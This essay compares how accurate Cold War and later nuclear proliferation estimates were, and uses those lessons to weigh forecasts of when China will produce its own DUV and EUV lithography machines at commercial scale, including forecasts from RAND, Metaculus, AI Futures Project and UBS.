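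Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates by several countries and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Bollfrass wrote in Good Authority that US and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Pakistan was among the countries US intelligence underestimated.

The two counts probably differ partly because they use different units. An agency that reports every year for 20 years that a country has no bomb programme may be right 20 times, but this is at most one success in a count by country. That could explain the gap in accuracy, but not why one count finds mostly overestimates and the other mostly underestimates. The periods they cover may matter for that, since several of the best-known overestimates, such as those of Iraq in 2002, came after the Cold War.

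Other studies suggest that accuracy also depends on who makes the forecast and when. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examined close to 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80% of those that Miller could test were correct. The assessments went from very inaccurate early on to very accurate later, which Miller attributes to learning from the failures. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) found that most forecasts of how far nuclear weapons would spread were too pessimistic, particularly those by independent experts. But expertise does seem to help, since specialists in *Long range subjective probability* (2016) beat generalists at predicting proliferation 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

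Bollfrass also found that estimates were better for countries under stricter IAEA inspections and worse for programmes that relied heavily on imports. The second result is surprising because purchases leave traces, but foreign governments can follow a shipment without knowing how well the buyer will use it.

### Capable states that built nothing

*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) criticises estimates of nuclear latency, which is how quickly a state could build a bomb if it chose to. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons and could do so if they had the fissile material. Greenpeace restated this as a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build bombs within months.

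Academic indexes made a similar mistake. One listed 48 states with a latent nuclear weapons capability in 1992, based on indicators such as steel, nitric acid and car production. It counted uranium as something any state could buy and left out the ability to enrich it. North Korea was missing from the list, although it had already removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor. A later index rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a bomb in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one in 2006.

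Engineering studies do better because they start with fissile material, but Sagan thinks they neglect politics. Wohlstetter's team estimated in 1977 that nine states, including Japan, West Germany, Canada and Sweden, could each have a bomb within a year. Of these, only South Africa ever built any. The team based its figures on American experience and assumed that each government would be united and competent.

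In a 2006 study, Robert Harney and colleagues listed 196 tasks needed to get from uranium concentrate to a first small arsenal, and estimated that they would take about six and a half years, or five in a crash programme. Sagan thinks a badly run state might take longer, while one with a stolen design and little concern for safety could skip many of the tests and finish sooner.

Historical averages are hard to use too. A US national laboratory found that 18 countries had shown interest in centrifuges, but only seven had produced more than gram quantities of material. Production took 14 years on average, compared with Kemp's 25 months, which cover only the development of a basic machine. Sagan objects that the 14-year average mixes rich countries with poor ones, and early programmes with later ones that faced tighter export controls.

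### Forecasts about Chinese chips

Claims that China could not get past 14 nm, or later 7 nm, often lacked a date or a quantity. The American controls of October 2022 set the threshold for logic chips at 16 or 14 nm, but SMIC was already shipping 7 nm chips. In September 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told Congress there was no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". That may have been true at the time, but two years later there was such evidence.

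More careful forecasters have defined what they mean by catching up. In 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a crowd of forecasters two questions about machines fast enough for high-volume manufacturing, planning to compare their answers with those of RAND's own analysts. It set a minimum speed for each type of machine but chose not to score the answers. The prediction site Metaculus has looser questions. One, DerMannOhneEigenschaften's *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023), had a forecast of 80% in 2025.

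| Date | Forecaster | Forecast or question | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ASML's chief executive | China is 10 to 15 years behind | Open |
| 2024 | RAND's crowd | Chinese immersion machines printing at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026? | None known |
| 2024 | RAND's crowd | Chinese EUV machines printing at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030? | Open |
| 2025 | Metaculus | 80% chance of a Chinese immersion machine in volume production before 2028 | Open |
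| 2025 | Metaculus | 90% chance of a Chinese fab using EUV in volume production before 2033 | Open |
| March 2026 | Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | Fully domestic DUV and "pre-commercial" EUV by 2030 | Open |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | 7 nm-capable DUV at commercial scale in 2032–38, EUV in 2037–44 | Open |
| September 2026 | UBS | Immersion DUV in volume in two to five years, no real substitute for ASML's EUV within ten | Open |

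Several of these forecasts may prove right or wrong depending on how one reads them. If ASML's chief executive meant that China would stay 10 to 15 years behind, China should make 5 nm chips with EUV between 2030 and 2035, since TSMC began in 2020. If he meant that China needed another 10 to 15 years to get there, the range is 2034 to 2039. AI Futures Project notes that "pre-commercial" could describe any of ASML's EUV machines from 2006 to 2019.

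Differences in wording explain only part of the disagreement between the forecasts. Metaculus's 90% chance of volume production with EUV before 2033 is very hard to reconcile with AI Futures Project's earliest date of 2037, unless the fab imports its EUV machines.

### Adding ASML's development times to Chinese start dates

AI Futures Project estimated when Chinese immersion machines that can make 7 nm chips, and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips, would be in large-scale commercial use. For each type of machine, it measured how long ASML or the industry as a whole took to reach that point from an earlier stage, then added that time to the year when China reached a similar stage.

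| Machine | Time taken outside China | Chinese start | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| DUV | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 2018 | 2011, SMEE's first DUV machine | 2038 |
| DUV | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to its 7 nm-capable model (2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2033 |
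| DUV | 11 years, from 2007 to 2018 | 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV | 23 years, from the industry consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 2015, Made in China 2025 | 2038 |
| EUV | 23 years | 2021, serious Chinese effort | 2044 |
| EUV | 12 years, from ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to 2020 | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
| EUV | 14 years, from ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to 2020 | 2025 | 2039 |

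The midpoint for DUV is about 2035, whether counting from the start of the effort or from the prototype. For EUV it is 2041 counting from the start and 2038 counting from the prototype. AI Futures Project treats these dates as a starting point to adjust using other evidence, and it settles on the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV.

The method relies almost entirely on one company's history, and the choice of start date changes the forecast by years. The latest EUV date looks too pessimistic, because it would mean China needed 19 years to get from the Shenzhen prototype to volume production, whereas ASML needed 12 to 14 from a similar stage.

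The Swiss bank UBS reached a similar forecast by comparing patents. Its analysts judged that China's EUV technology was about where ASML's had been in 2004, some 15 years before ASML's volume production, Now Finance (2026) reports. If China took as long, counting from 2026, it would reach volume production around 2041. However, the comparison relies heavily on patents for light sources and lasers, and the light source seems to be the most advanced part of the Chinese effort, so a comparison of mirror patents might have given a later date.

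### The news of July 2026

A few weeks after AI Futures Project published its forecast, news broke of Aishengna's immersion DUV machines. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on the trade site ChinaTechNews, contrasted the news with the forecast under a headline about analysts who "wrote off" China's ambitions. "At the earliest" is inaccurate, because the forecast's range for DUV starts in 2032.

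The news does not refute the forecast, which was about machines making 7 nm chips on a commercial scale. The first few machines reported in the news had yet to be proven in working fabs, which can take months. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the step as a move towards limited commercial deployment.

AI Futures Project had also allowed for something like this. It knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and expected its machine to resemble one that ASML shipped in 2009. ASML produced its 7 nm-capable model six years after that, and TSMC used immersion machines for 7 nm production nine years after. Adding those intervals to 2027 again gives 2033 for a 7 nm-capable Chinese machine and 2036 for 7 nm production with Chinese machines. Deliveries in 2026 put China perhaps a year ahead of this schedule.

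China could still reach the DUV milestone sooner than forecast. If Chinese output doubled every year from the 20 machines planned for 2027, it would reach 160 in 2030, more than ASML shipped in 2025. If SMIC were making 7 nm chips on most of them, China would have passed the milestone at least two years before the forecast's earliest date. AI Futures Project considers the number of domestic machines SMIC uses in production one of the best signs to watch.

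People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a prototype because it isn't yet a product. India's 1974 test showed that it could build a bomb, though the test did not give it an arsenal.

### Secrecy and changing effort

Forecasters rely on public information, and the most advanced work is often secret. The public did not learn of the Shenzhen EUV prototype until months after its completion, so anyone who applied AI Futures Project's method in the summer of 2025 would have had no prototype to count from. If China has made a year of unreported progress since then, the two dates based on the prototype should be a year earlier.

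Secrecy can also make forecasts too early, because people may fill gaps in their knowledge with their fears. Zegart describes a 2001 Sunday Times report that Iraq had secretly tested a nuclear bomb. An academic who examined satellite images for the newspaper thought they showed a huge rectangular structure at the entrance to a shaft, but a former UN inspector recognised an irrigated field in the same images.

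Forecasters also tend to treat the other side's effort as fixed. CIA's *Watching the Bear* observes that US analysts estimating Soviet forces almost never recognised that the Soviet Union might be reacting to American programmes. Forecasts can change behaviour too. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and fears of this kind helped produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sagan calls Wohlstetter's study "a kind of self-denying prophecy", because it encouraged tighter American controls. Some overestimates in the nuclear record may therefore have been reasonable when analysts made them.

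Chip controls may increase China's effort to catch up. The method based on the Shenzhen prototype assumes that China will go from prototype to production at ASML's pace, which would take another 12 to 14 years. But China has so far taken six years to do what took the industry nine to eleven. If it keeps up that relative speed, the remaining time falls to between six and a half and nine years, and EUV production begins between 2031 and 2034. Those dates are probably too early, because copying helps less in the later stages.

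New controls could also make a forecast out of date. In *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), the analysts quoted do not think Chinese machines endanger ASML's dominance unless the United States intervenes. If the MATCH Act cuts off ASML's immersion machines, SMIC will have to use Chinese ones and help improve them. But SMIC would also have fewer working machines for the other layers of its test chips, so it is uncertain whether the cutoff would speed or slow China's progress in the first few years.
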